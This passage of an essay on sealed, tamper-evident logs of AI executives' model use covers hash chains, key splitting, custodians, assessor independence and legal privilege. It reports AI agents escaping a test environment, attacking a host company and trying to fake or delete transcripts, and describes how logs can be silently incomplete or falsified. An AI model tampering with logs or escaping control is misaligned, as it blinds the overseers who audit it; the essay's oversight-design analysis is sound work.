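These methods ensure that a deletion shows, but they don't prevent it. To prevent deletion, Schneier and Kelsey recommended media that a machine can write to only once, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout, and mentioned that the astronomer Cliff Stoll had attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Modern write-once storage prevents records from being changed or deleted before a set date. Without write-once media, investigators might have proof that someone had destroyed entries from the week of a suspected plot, but no way to find out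 what was in them.

Write-once storage does not help if somebody destroys the only copy of the decryption key, because the entries would survive but nobody could read them. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe destroying keys as a deliberate way to erase data, for example to meet privacy rules.

### From digital timestamps to AI agents

In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records by their hashes to timestamp digital documents so that nobody could backdate them. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes another system for recording AI agents, traces the idea from their work through Schneier and Kelsey and then Crosby and Wallach to Certificate Transparency. Certificate Transparency keeps public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and it showed that Merkle trees work at the scale of the internet.

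The agent-logging papers of 2026 mostly combine these older parts, and several say so. They also add evidence that AI developers have not been using them. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the official documentation of eleven popular tools for tracing what agents do and found that none made its stored records tamper-evident. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

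They also better specify what to record. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event eight fields, including what the model proposed, who approved it, what ran, what changed as a result, and which other agent asked for it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that the same record also cover decisions about the models, such as who authorised a training run or waived a rule. This would be valuable if a secret loyalty were suspected, since the evidence might be in an approval rather than a conversation.

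AI agents could also tamper with a log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to outside investigators, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and some tried to fake, edit or delete the transcripts. An executive's agent with access to company systems might tamper with the log too, with or without instructions, which is another reason to keep it where neither the executive nor the agent can reach it.

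### Why an intact log may still be incomplete

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves, by comparing two possible histories, that no protection of a log's entries can establish that the log is complete.

In one case, an agent takes two actions, both with permission, and logs both. In another, it also takes a third action without permission and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, as are the hash chain, the signatures and any head held by an outsider, because they cover only the entries the agent wrote. An auditor with only this evidence must reach the same verdict in both cases, and a verdict that every action had permission would be false in the second. The auditor can therefore conclude only that the log does not settle whether every action had permission.

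Proving that something happened is easier than proving that it didn't. In their model, one authentic record of a forbidden action is enough if a complete list of permissions shows that nobody had allowed it. A sealed log could likewise show that a chief executive asked a model on 2 June how to get rid of two directors, but it could not by itself show that a chief executive never asked.

Under this model, the party under audit is assumed to leave actions out at times but never to invent them. That is reasonable for a company defending itself, but less so for a log that people might use against one another. A rival who controlled the recording system could insert a damning query under the chief executive's name, and the chain would protect it just as it protects real ones. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that NovaFabric has a similar weakness, because whoever holds the signing key can sign a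 false record that no later check will detect.

### The experiment with 28 false records

Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain exposed none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept elsewhere exposed all 28. Dai and colleagues studied harnesses, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually writes the record of what happened.

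Researchers added a hash chain to the record that aider, a coding harness, keeps of its own runs, then made it falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because a hash chain can detect only changes made after the harness writes a record, and nobody had made any.

A separate process had logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, as well as the programs that ran and the files that changed. The researchers compared the two records, counting anything found only in the outside log as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as a fabrication. The comparison found all 28.

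This was an easy test, since the researchers had falsified the records themselves. In later, harder tests on 84 runs with a model from another company, using rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the clean records. It also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had silently dropped some of the model's replies on 19 of 28 runs, although its records looked complete and orderly.

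Careful reading was a poor substitute. The best AI reader caught about half of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. A panel of human readers caught 37% of the altered records. A smooth, plausible sequence of queries in an executive's log is therefore weak evidence that the log is unaltered.

If the operator of the outside log rewrote it, Dai and colleagues could still check the copies kept by the company that supplied the model. They retrieved 708 of these, and every one matched. But when the chief executive of an AI company uses its own model, the supplier and the operator are the same firm, so no independent copy exists unless somebody deliberately creates one. The custodian should therefore receive each entry as it is made.

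### Finding the gaps

The most useful step is to choose carefully where the log is written. The server that runs the model can log every request it receives, whether from a chat window, a coding tool or an agent, while an app on the executive's laptop misses requests that reach the model by any other route. Dai and colleagues closed off other routes by placing each run on a network whose only exit led through the logging software. No connection bypassed the software in 84 runs.

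Somebody still has to verify that the server is running the logging code. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using a secure area of the processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. They have not built this, and they warn that an attacker might steal the key the proof relies on. It would still be better than trusting a setting that one engineer can switch off.

Sequence numbers help expose entries that go missing later. If every request receives the next number, a log that jumps from 311 to 313 has a gap. Beshane's system rejects any log with such a jump, and if it fails to write an entry, it stops instead of continuing with the next number. But a request that never receives a number leaves no gap. To prevent this, the server could run the model only after the custodian has acknowledged the request, and release the answer only after the custodian has acknowledged the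 answer too.

Waiting until each record is safely on disk slows a busy public service. Beshane found that it raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut capacity from about 27,000 requests a second to 242. An executive making 40 queries a day would not notice the difference. Outages in the custodian's systems are a harder problem. An emergency route around the log is an obvious loophole, so it would be better to store entries locally, encrypted with changing keys, and send them as soon as the connection returns.

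The log should also record periods of inactivity. *Auditable logs?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, advises adding to the chain at scheduled intervals as well as whenever something important happens. For an executive's log, the server could write a "no activity" entry every hour. The custodian could then tell whether the executive had not used the model or the recorder had failed, and would notice within about an hour if entries stopped arriving. Anthropic's missing flags went unnoticed for eleven months. An unexplained gap might even justify opening part of the log, depending on the triggers.

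Regular entries would not expose a selective gap, in which the recorder works normally but skips certain conversations. Detecting one requires a second record to compare with the log. Computing use could serve as that record, because every answer takes processor time whether or not anyone logs it. An independent meter could count the requests that reach the processors, or measure the amount of text generated, for comparison with the log. None of these papers tested this idea on computing use. A rough comparison would miss forty unlogged exchanges a day in a large company's total, though it might catch somebody running a private copy of the model for weeks. Catching a single missing conversation would take an exact count of requests, from equipment that the company could not adjust.

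Even a perfect log will show nothing of what an executive does outside the recorded systems, as with Kim's use of an outside chatbot.

### Who was behind the request?

Executives delegate model use to staff and agents. A chief of staff may type the chief executive's question, or the chief executive may give one broad instruction to an agent that starts ten other agents. A log of only the chief executive's own account would miss much of this use, and extending the log to everyone would not show whose idea each request was.

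Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an email that an agent appears to have sent. The mail system shows which account sent it, but a person might have used the same account, so the auditor cannot tell who was responsible. A click on a "confirm" button is also weak evidence when the agent's own software records it. They recommend that a separate system record each approval and tie it to the exact action, including details such as the recipient and attachment.

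When agents pass work to one another, the log can preserve the chain of requests. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' scheme, each agent's entry includes the identity of the agent that requested the work, the hash of the earlier request, and the limits of the authority passed on. They recommend a signed token for work that crosses from one organisation to another, so that nobody can make up the authority. An investigator could then trace an action back through ten agents to the person who started the first.

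The company could require human assistants who use a sensitive model on someone's behalf to name that person first. A loyal assistant might omit the name or lie, and the log would not capture a spoken instruction. But it would still contain the assistant's own queries, if the scheme covered the executive's staff as well as the executive.

### Keeping the evidence sound for years

A court may need to rely on a sealed log ten years after the entries were made, and cryptography can weaken in that time. In 2004 researchers found collisions, which are different inputs with the same hash, in MD5, a hash function published in 1992. In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey named SHA-1 as suitable for their log, and in 2017 researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Anyone still running such a log with SHA-1 would have needed to replace the hash function before then.

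A designer can prepare for the chance that part of a log will weaken, and the remedy depends on the part. Nobody can say which part of a log built today will weaken first.

If a signature scheme breaks, an attacker could forge a signed log head and give it an old date. The usual remedy is for an outside timestamping service to sign the log head and its old signature under a stronger scheme while the old scheme is still sound. The new signature shows that the old one existed before anyone could have forged it. A head that the custodian wrote down in 2026, or that a newspaper printed, does not depend on a signature in the same way.

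To replace a hash function, the custodian has to hash every encrypted entry again with the new function, which it can do without reading the entries, and lodge the new head outside before the old function fails. Rehashing only the old head would not be enough, because someone who could find collisions in the old function might swap an entry without changing that head. Brömme suggests SHA-512 as a cautious choice for long-lived records, though SHA-256 remains approved for use in the United States.

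Encryption is the hardest to renew. The custodian can wrap the old encrypted entries in a new, stronger layer, leaving the original bytes intact so that their hashes still match. But someone who stole a copy earlier can keep it until the old encryption breaks and then read every question the chief executive asked. It is therefore worth encrypting the log from the first entry with methods designed to resist quantum computers, and keeping as few copies as the scheme safely can.

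## Who should hold the log, and who should hold the keys?

Any copy of a sealed log could be stolen, so it matters who keeps it and who can read it. The custodian stores the encrypted log, and the key holders can decrypt it. If one organisation did both jobs, its staff could read the chief executive's questions whenever they liked, and so could anyone who hacked or bribed them. If different organisations do the two jobs, someone who breaks into the custodian's servers gets only encrypted data, and a corrupt key holder has no log to decrypt.

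A custodian mostly needs good security. It must have secure storage, staff who notice when entries stop arriving, and a contract that forbids early deletion. Independence matters most for a key holder, because it may have nothing to do for years except keep a small piece of data safe, and then have to decide, against the wishes of a powerful chief executive, that a trigger has occurred.

The company never needs the key that opens the log. In public-key encryption, one key locks data and a different key unlocks it, so the company's servers can lock each new entry while the unlocking key stays outside the company.

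### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Independence from executives | Security | Legal exposure | Who pays | Best role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | Varies, since a chief executive may influence who joins the board | Often weak | Subpoenas, and legal duties to the company | The company | Key holder |
| Audit firm | Professional rules require it, but the company is a client | Strong | Subpoenas and professional discipline | The company | Key holder |
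| Commercial escrow agent | Neutral by contract | Strong | Subpoenas, but few duties beyond the contract | Usually the company | Custodian |
| Assessor such as METR | No fee to lose, but needs the company's cooperation | Designed for small amounts of sensitive material | Subpoenas and confidentiality agreements | Mostly donors | Key holder |
| Regulator | High, unless the government has its own interest | Mixed | Freedom-of-information requests and political pressure | Taxpayers | Key holder |
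| Court | High | Mixed | Low | Taxpayers | Ordering holders to act |

Independent directors have the clearest duty to check a chief executive, but they may not be able to withstand one. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who voted to remove him lost their seats. If those directors had been the only key holders, control of the log would have changed hands during the dispute.

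Auditors are used to handling confidential records under professional rules, but those rules have failed before. As regulators began investigating Enron in 2001, staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded large quantities of Enron documents. Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron the previous year, more than half of it for work other than auditing. An audit firm that also sells consulting to an AI company would have a similar reason to please its client.

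A regulator doesn't depend on the company for money, but it answers to political leaders, who might be allies of the executive or might want material to use against a company they dislike. Courts are better protected from both kinds of political pressure, but they are not set up to store other people's secrets. In January 2021, after a suspected breach of their electronic filing system, US federal courts began requiring highly sensitive documents to be filed on paper. A judge who holds no key could still order the key holders to open the log.

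In one workable arrangement, an escrow agent would store the log, and an audit firm, an assessor, a regulator, a retired judge and a committee of independent directors would each hold part of the key. The company could pay several years' costs into a trust at the start so that it couldn't punish a holder by withholding fees.

### Splitting the key

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a threshold scheme, a way to split a key so that a set number of holders can rebuild it but any smaller number learn nothing about it. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. The key is the place where the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the curve.

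Suppose the key is the number 6 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The scheme picks two more numbers at random, say 2 and 1, to make the curve 6 + 2x + x². Holder 1 gets the curve's value at x = 1, holder 2 its value at x = 2, and so on. The arithmetic wraps around to 0 after 16, as on a clock, so holder 3's value of 21 becomes 4.

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
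| 6 + 2x + x² | 9 | 14 | 21 | 30 | 41 |
| Share on the 17-number clock | 9 | 14 | 4 | 13 | 7 |

To recover the key, holders 1, 2 and 3 take three times the first share, subtract three times the second and add the third. This gives 27 − 42 + 4 = −11, which is 6 on the clock. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers.

Holders 1 and 2 alone can only work out that 27 − 42 = −15, which is 2 on the clock. They know the key is 2 plus the third share, but the third share could be any number from 0 to 16. The key could therefore also be any of those numbers, and they know no more about it than someone with no shares. A real key has 256 bits, and the clock is correspondingly larger.

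In the simplest version, one computer creates the key and hands out the shares, so whoever controls that computer could keep a copy. Rebuilding the key to open the log would again put the whole key in one place. Cryptographers have solved both problems. The holders can generate the key jointly, so that nobody ever sees all of it. To open an entry, three holders can each use their share to partly decrypt it, and combining their results reveals the text. Using a new key every month, or even every day, would limit how much each opening reveals.

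Requiring any three of five holders to open the log protects against both corrupt and unavailable holders. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders from five. Including the cases where four or five are corrupt raises this to about 0.12%, or one in 860. The log stays shut if three or more holders are unavailable. If each has a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed, again independently, the chance of this is roughly 0.9% (0.81% for exactly three and about 0.05% for four or five).

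| Holders needed | Chance that enough are corrupt to open the log | Chance that too few are available to open it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring every keyholder to take part is the safest option against corruption, but it would often make the log impossible to open. In November 2025, for example, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to repeat its leadership election because it needed all three trustees to unlock the votes, and one had lost their key. For the new election it required two of the three.

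Three corrupt key holders would still need a copy of the log. If the custodian has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that corrupt holders and the custodian could read the log together falls to about 0.006%.

### When one holder's corruption affects the others

These figures hold only if the holders are corrupted independently. Suppose three of the five are close friends, and anyone who wins over one of them wins over all three. The chance that this group is corrupt is then 5%, which is about 43 times the figure for independent holders and the same as for a single key holder.

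Shared pressure has the same effect. If there is a 2% chance of an event that compromises at least three holders at once, such as a secret government order or a threat to stop paying them, the total risk rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%. Making each holder more honest would barely reduce that risk.

Friendship is a realistic concern in AI safety, where many people have worked, studied or lived together. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. These ties aren't evidence that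 anyone at METR has behaved improperly. But if the assessor, a director and a retired official all came from the same social circle, the company should probably count them as one holder.

Key holders can also refuse for the same reason. In a three-of-five scheme, three loyal friends of the chief executive could keep the log shut by declining to use their shares. Choosing holders with different professions and sources of income would help, as would giving no executive a say in more than one or two of the appointments. Choosing some holders from other countries would make it harder for one government to compel three of them, but also harder for a court to enforce a legitimate order.

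### What brokers and software companies already do

US stockbrokers have kept records under similar rules for decades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them under Rule 17a-4 to keep business communications for at least three years and certain other records for six. From 1997 they could store these electronically, but only on write-once storage. In October 2022 the SEC amended the rule to allow ordinary storage if the firm keeps an audit trail that shows every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it, and that allows someone to recreate the original record.

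The rule also covers firms that will not cooperate. It used to require a firm with electronic records to have an outside party with independent access to them, which signed an undertaking to give them to the regulator if the firm did not. Firms complained that giving an outsider access to all their records was a security risk. Since the 2022 amendments, a firm can have one of its own senior executives sign the undertaking instead.

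That may be good enough when a regulator is pursuing misconduct by traders, but it would be a poor choice for a log of the executives' own activity, because the chief executive could choose or dismiss the person who signs. The older version, with an outside party, is a better model. Write-once storage is also safer than an audit trail here, because the company's own staff would run the system that produces the trail. Rule 17a-4 shows that a large industry can keep its communications in long-term, tamper-resistant storage. But employees, some of them senior, got around the rule by discussing business in WhatsApp and text messages that their firms did not keep. From 2021 the SEC fined dozens of firms over this, including $125 million for JPMorgan's brokerage.

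The regulator can inspect brokers' records at any time, whereas a sealed log is opened only on a defined trigger. Software escrow is a closer match. A business that depends on a supplier's software may worry that the supplier will go bankrupt and leave nobody able to maintain it, so the supplier deposits the source code with an escrow agent. The agent releases the code to the customer if a condition in their contract is met, typically the supplier's insolvency or failure to provide support.

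Escrow agents are good at following instructions but avoid deciding who is right in a dispute. In a common form of agreement, the customer tells the agent that a release condition has occurred, and the agent passes the notice to the supplier. If the supplier does not object within a set period, often ten business days, the agent releases the code. If it does object, the agent keeps the code until the two sides agree or a court or arbitrator decides.

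An AI company could use much of this, including the neutral agent and the written conditions. But if an executive had the supplier's right to object, they could use it to delay opening the log, and ten days might be too long during an attempt to seize power. The contract would need somebody who could settle a dispute quickly. With source code, a customer can also pay the agent to test whether a deposit is complete and works, while the custodian of a sealed log has to rely on the proofs and outside records to show that the encrypted log is intact.

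### How independent are today's AI assessors?

Several AI companies have let assessors see confidential material. One of these assessors, METR, has been unusually open about how its dependence on the companies affects its work. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared information about how they used and monitored those models.

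The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR noted this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

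METR also admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says future assessments need clearer disclosure standards.

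A key holder would have a simpler job than an assessor, because it would only have to decide whether a condition had been met, not write a report or negotiate its wording. That makes some of METR's compromises less relevant. But opening a chief executive's private conversations would damage a relationship far more than an unflattering paragraph would, so an organisation that needs the company's goodwill for its other work would feel more pressure when deciding whether to open the log. Letting the company withdraw from the scheme silently would be even worse, because nobody would learn that the log had stopped.

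METR doesn't charge for its assessments. It is funded by donations, though companies also give it access to their models and free tokens to use them. It has a policy for disclosing conflicts of interest that it can't remove. This is better than relying on fees from the company being assessed, but a nonprofit that studies frontier models can't do much without access to them.

Terms can also vary between projects. In June 2026, after the pilot, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

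#### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that a team from METR would get employee-like access. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace, and internal tool access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions in categories set beforehand, but it also decides what belongs in them.

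The first results appeared on 5 November. Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say how they affected its findings.

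METR also published a conclusion that Anthropic might not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Gyges's claim that METR cannot be a meaningful check looks too strong, because METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, even if readers could not see much of the evidence. Gyges's point that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it is stronger.

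Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there by invitation. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Public funding would also help settle who pays a key holder.

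#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors in November 2026. In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that.

Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and a workspace, but it isn't otherwise paying Transluce. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant any requests for more access, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce isn't allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and executives' use of those models would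 probably matter most.

Transluce can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Sending sensitive material to a committee of directors instead of management is a useful precedent for a sealed log. This arrangement would protect against an executive only if the committee could resist that executive, which OpenAI's board struggled to do in 2023.

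The other agreements vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the people overseeing them. Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let the team publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

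Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem free to talk to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, and that they may ask to speak to employees not on the pre-approved list.

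Neither company has announced a scope that includes executives' own use of the models. Apollo will examine records of internal use, which could include some of an executive's sessions, but it will be looking for subversion by the model. Independent researchers have also concentrated on the models. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from a research centre on AI governance, recommends that assessors start with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that apply to them, and model alignment. Assessments of those areas would largely miss misuse by a chief executive, as would the companies' own monitoring.

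### A target for spies and thieves

A log of everything the heads of AI companies have asked their models, with a built-in way to open it, would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. It could contain plans for unreleased models, security weaknesses, negotiating positions and personal troubles useful for blackmail. Security experts have argued against systems of this general kind since the 1990s.

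In April 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let investigators decrypt them. Two government agencies would each hold one part of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could ask for both parts. Privacy advocates and technology companies objected, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could bypass the feature that gave investigators access and still use the encryption. The government abandoned the plan a few years later.

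In 2015, Harold Abelson and fourteen other security experts wrote *Keys Under Doormats* in response to officials' renewed requests for access to encrypted phones and messages. They argued that such access makes systems more complicated, and so more likely to contain mistakes. They also argued that it rules out forward security, because designers can no longer discard each key after use, and that it creates a concentrated target, since whoever steals the access keys can read everything those keys protect.

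In 2004 and 2005, for example, intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024, hackers linked to China reached systems that US phone companies used for court-ordered wiretaps.

Outside assessors already face a smaller version of this problem. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, warn that giving evaluators remote access to a model's inner workings creates opportunities for theft and manipulation, including by states. They recommend matching protections to the likely attackers' abilities and intentions, and combining technical measures with physical and legal ones. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a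 codename. These precautions seem adequate for protecting one share of a key. A small nonprofit would find it much harder to protect the whole log from a determined government, which is another reason to leave storage to a specialist.

Supporters of a sealed log have some good replies to Abelson and colleagues. A sealed log would cover perhaps a few dozen people, who would accept it as a condition of holding an unusually powerful job, whereas the Clipper chip and its successors would have affected millions who had done nothing to invite it. Police also wanted fast, secret and routine access, so the keys had to be easy to reach. Keyholders should rarely need to open an executive's log, so they could keep their shares of the key on offline devices in safes and meet in person to use them.

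The company's servers must also process each question in readable form to answer it, so a spy who has already broken into the servers can read new questions without touching the log. The log adds danger mainly by preserving old conversations that an executive could otherwise delete, or that the company could delete on a schedule.

These replies weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. The calculation for three of five holders assumes that corruption is random, but an intelligence service would choose its targets. It could ignore the two best-protected holders and go after the other three. The scheme is therefore only as strong as its third-weakest holder, and spending more on the strongest one would achieve nothing. The best protections are probably to hold as little as possible, change keys often, and delete old entries.

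### How long to keep entries, and how to delete them

Storage costs are a minor consideration. An executive with 10,000 exchanges a year, at 20 kilobytes each, would produce 200 megabytes a year, and ten years of logs would fit on a cheap memory stick. Long sessions in which agents write code would take far more space, but the cost would still be small for an AI company.

How long to keep log entries depends on how long wrongdoing might stay hidden. The three years that Rule 17a-4 requires for communications would cover many commercial disputes. US prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges for a federal crime, so deleting entries sooner could destroy evidence they could still use. A secret loyalty might take even longer to surface, because an executive could have it trained into one model and passed on to later ones. Ten years seems a reasonable starting point for entries about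 training models or using models without safeguards, with a shorter period for everything else. Using two periods would require sorting encrypted entries without reading them. The server could label each entry with the model and tools involved, which would reveal a little about the executive's work but not what they asked.

Write-once storage makes early deletion difficult, and backup copies may survive after the original is deleted. Destroying the encryption key, the method Bindschaedler and colleagues describe, avoids both problems. If each month has its own key, split among five holders so that any three can reconstruct it, the key can't be recovered once three holders have destroyed their shares, because the two remaining shares are not enough. The encrypted entries can stay in place, and outsiders can still check that nobody has altered them.

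However, nobody can prove that they have destroyed every copy of a number. If three holders secretly kept their shares, they could still open the month's entries. Three holders friendly to the executive could also destroy their shares too soon. Each holder should therefore wait for the custodian's notice that the period has expired before destroying a share, and should keep it if a lawsuit or investigation might call for the entries. Dedicated hardware that prevents a share from being erased before a set date would be safer than relying on the holders to follow the rule.

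A chief executive who had agreed to the log could later withdraw consent and demand its deletion under European data-protection law, possibly just when it was about to become useful. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, for instance when the organisation no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it was relying on. The UK, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has almost the same rule.

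A company could avoid this by claiming a legitimate interest in preventing serious abuse by its leaders, instead of relying on consent, which is often a weak legal basis in employment anyway. An executive could still object, and the company would then have to show compelling reasons for keeping the data. Article 17 also makes exceptions for data that an organisation needs for legal claims or must keep under EU or national law. The exception for legal claims might not cover ten years of records kept in case a claim arises. The exception for legal obligations would be much stronger, but it requires an EU or national law that makes the log compulsory, so a Californian statute would not count.

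People mentioned in the log have rights too. A chief executive might ask a model about an employee's illness or how to get rid of a particular director, and neither would know they were in the log. The custodian couldn't find their data without opening the log. The company would have to explain this in its privacy notices and justify how long it keeps entries, because the GDPR does not allow an organisation to hold personal data for longer than it needs for the purpose of holding it.

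It is also unclear whether destroying a key legally counts as erasure. In 2018 the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, considered this question for blockchains, which are also designed to prevent deletion. It concluded that making data practically inaccessible, for example by deleting a key, comes close to the effect of erasure, but it left open whether the two are equivalent. The doubt is reasonable because encryption can weaken with age. A cautious company would destroy the keys on the day the period ends and have the custodian delete the encrypted entries as soon as the write-once storage allows, keeping only the hashes.

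## What may executives fairly keep secret?

Chief executives ask AI models about lawsuits, takeovers, employees' complaints and their own health, and they may have good reasons to keep any of it private. The protection each kind of secret deserves depends on how much harm it would do if someone read it, how long that harm would last, and who already has a right to know.

Most of these secrets need protection from competitors, stock traders or the public, so a few investigators who had promised confidentiality could read them without doing much damage. Legal advice is harder to handle because the law protects it from prosecutors and opponents in court, who are among the people most likely to want the log opened.

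### Legal advice

In US law, attorney-client privilege protects a conversation between a client and a lawyer if its purpose is to obtain or give legal advice and they intend to keep it confidential and do so. Rakoff (2026) restated this test in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal criminal case in New York, and explained that courts apply it narrowly because privilege keeps relevant evidence from them. Whoever claims the privilege has to prove that it applies, as a court in the District of Columbia repeated in *D.C. v. Meta*.

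Reading legal advice does harm mainly because clients who expect prosecutors to see their questions will tell their lawyers less and get worse advice. The secrecy has no natural end, since the US Supreme Court held in 1998 that attorney-client privilege generally survives even the client's death.

The company's privilege covers an executive's questions to its lawyers about company business. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) describes this privilege as belonging to the company, not the individual employee. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that control of the privilege passes to new managers when they take over. If a board dismissed its chief executive, the new leadership could therefore waive the privilege and let investigators read the entries. A chief executive who still controlled the company could keep asserting it.

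Executives also have their own privilege over conversations with a personal lawyer about their own legal position, and the company can't waive it.

The related work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a current or expected lawsuit, such as notes on strategy. An opponent can sometimes obtain this material by showing a strong need for it, but courts are very reluctant to expose anyone's thinking about the case.

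### Heppner and Warner

In February 2026 two federal judges considered whether these rules protect conversations with a chatbot, and they reached opposite results.

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a former executive of the financial company GWG Holdings, of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. When he learned that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports outlining his possible defence. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home in November 2025. His lawyers had not told him to use Claude, but he later shared the contents with them. Prosecutors agreed not to read the files until the judge ruled.

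Judge Jed Rakoff decided that the documents were not privileged. Claude is not a lawyer. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators, so Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Rakoff thought it was a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any, but found that he had not. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. They were not work product either, because Heppner had made them on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

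Sohyon Warner represented herself in an employment lawsuit against Gilbarco, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Patti (2026) denied the demand, mainly because it came after the deadline. He also ruled that the material was work product and that Warner had not waived protection by using ChatGPT. A person waives that protection by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, and Patti reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons".

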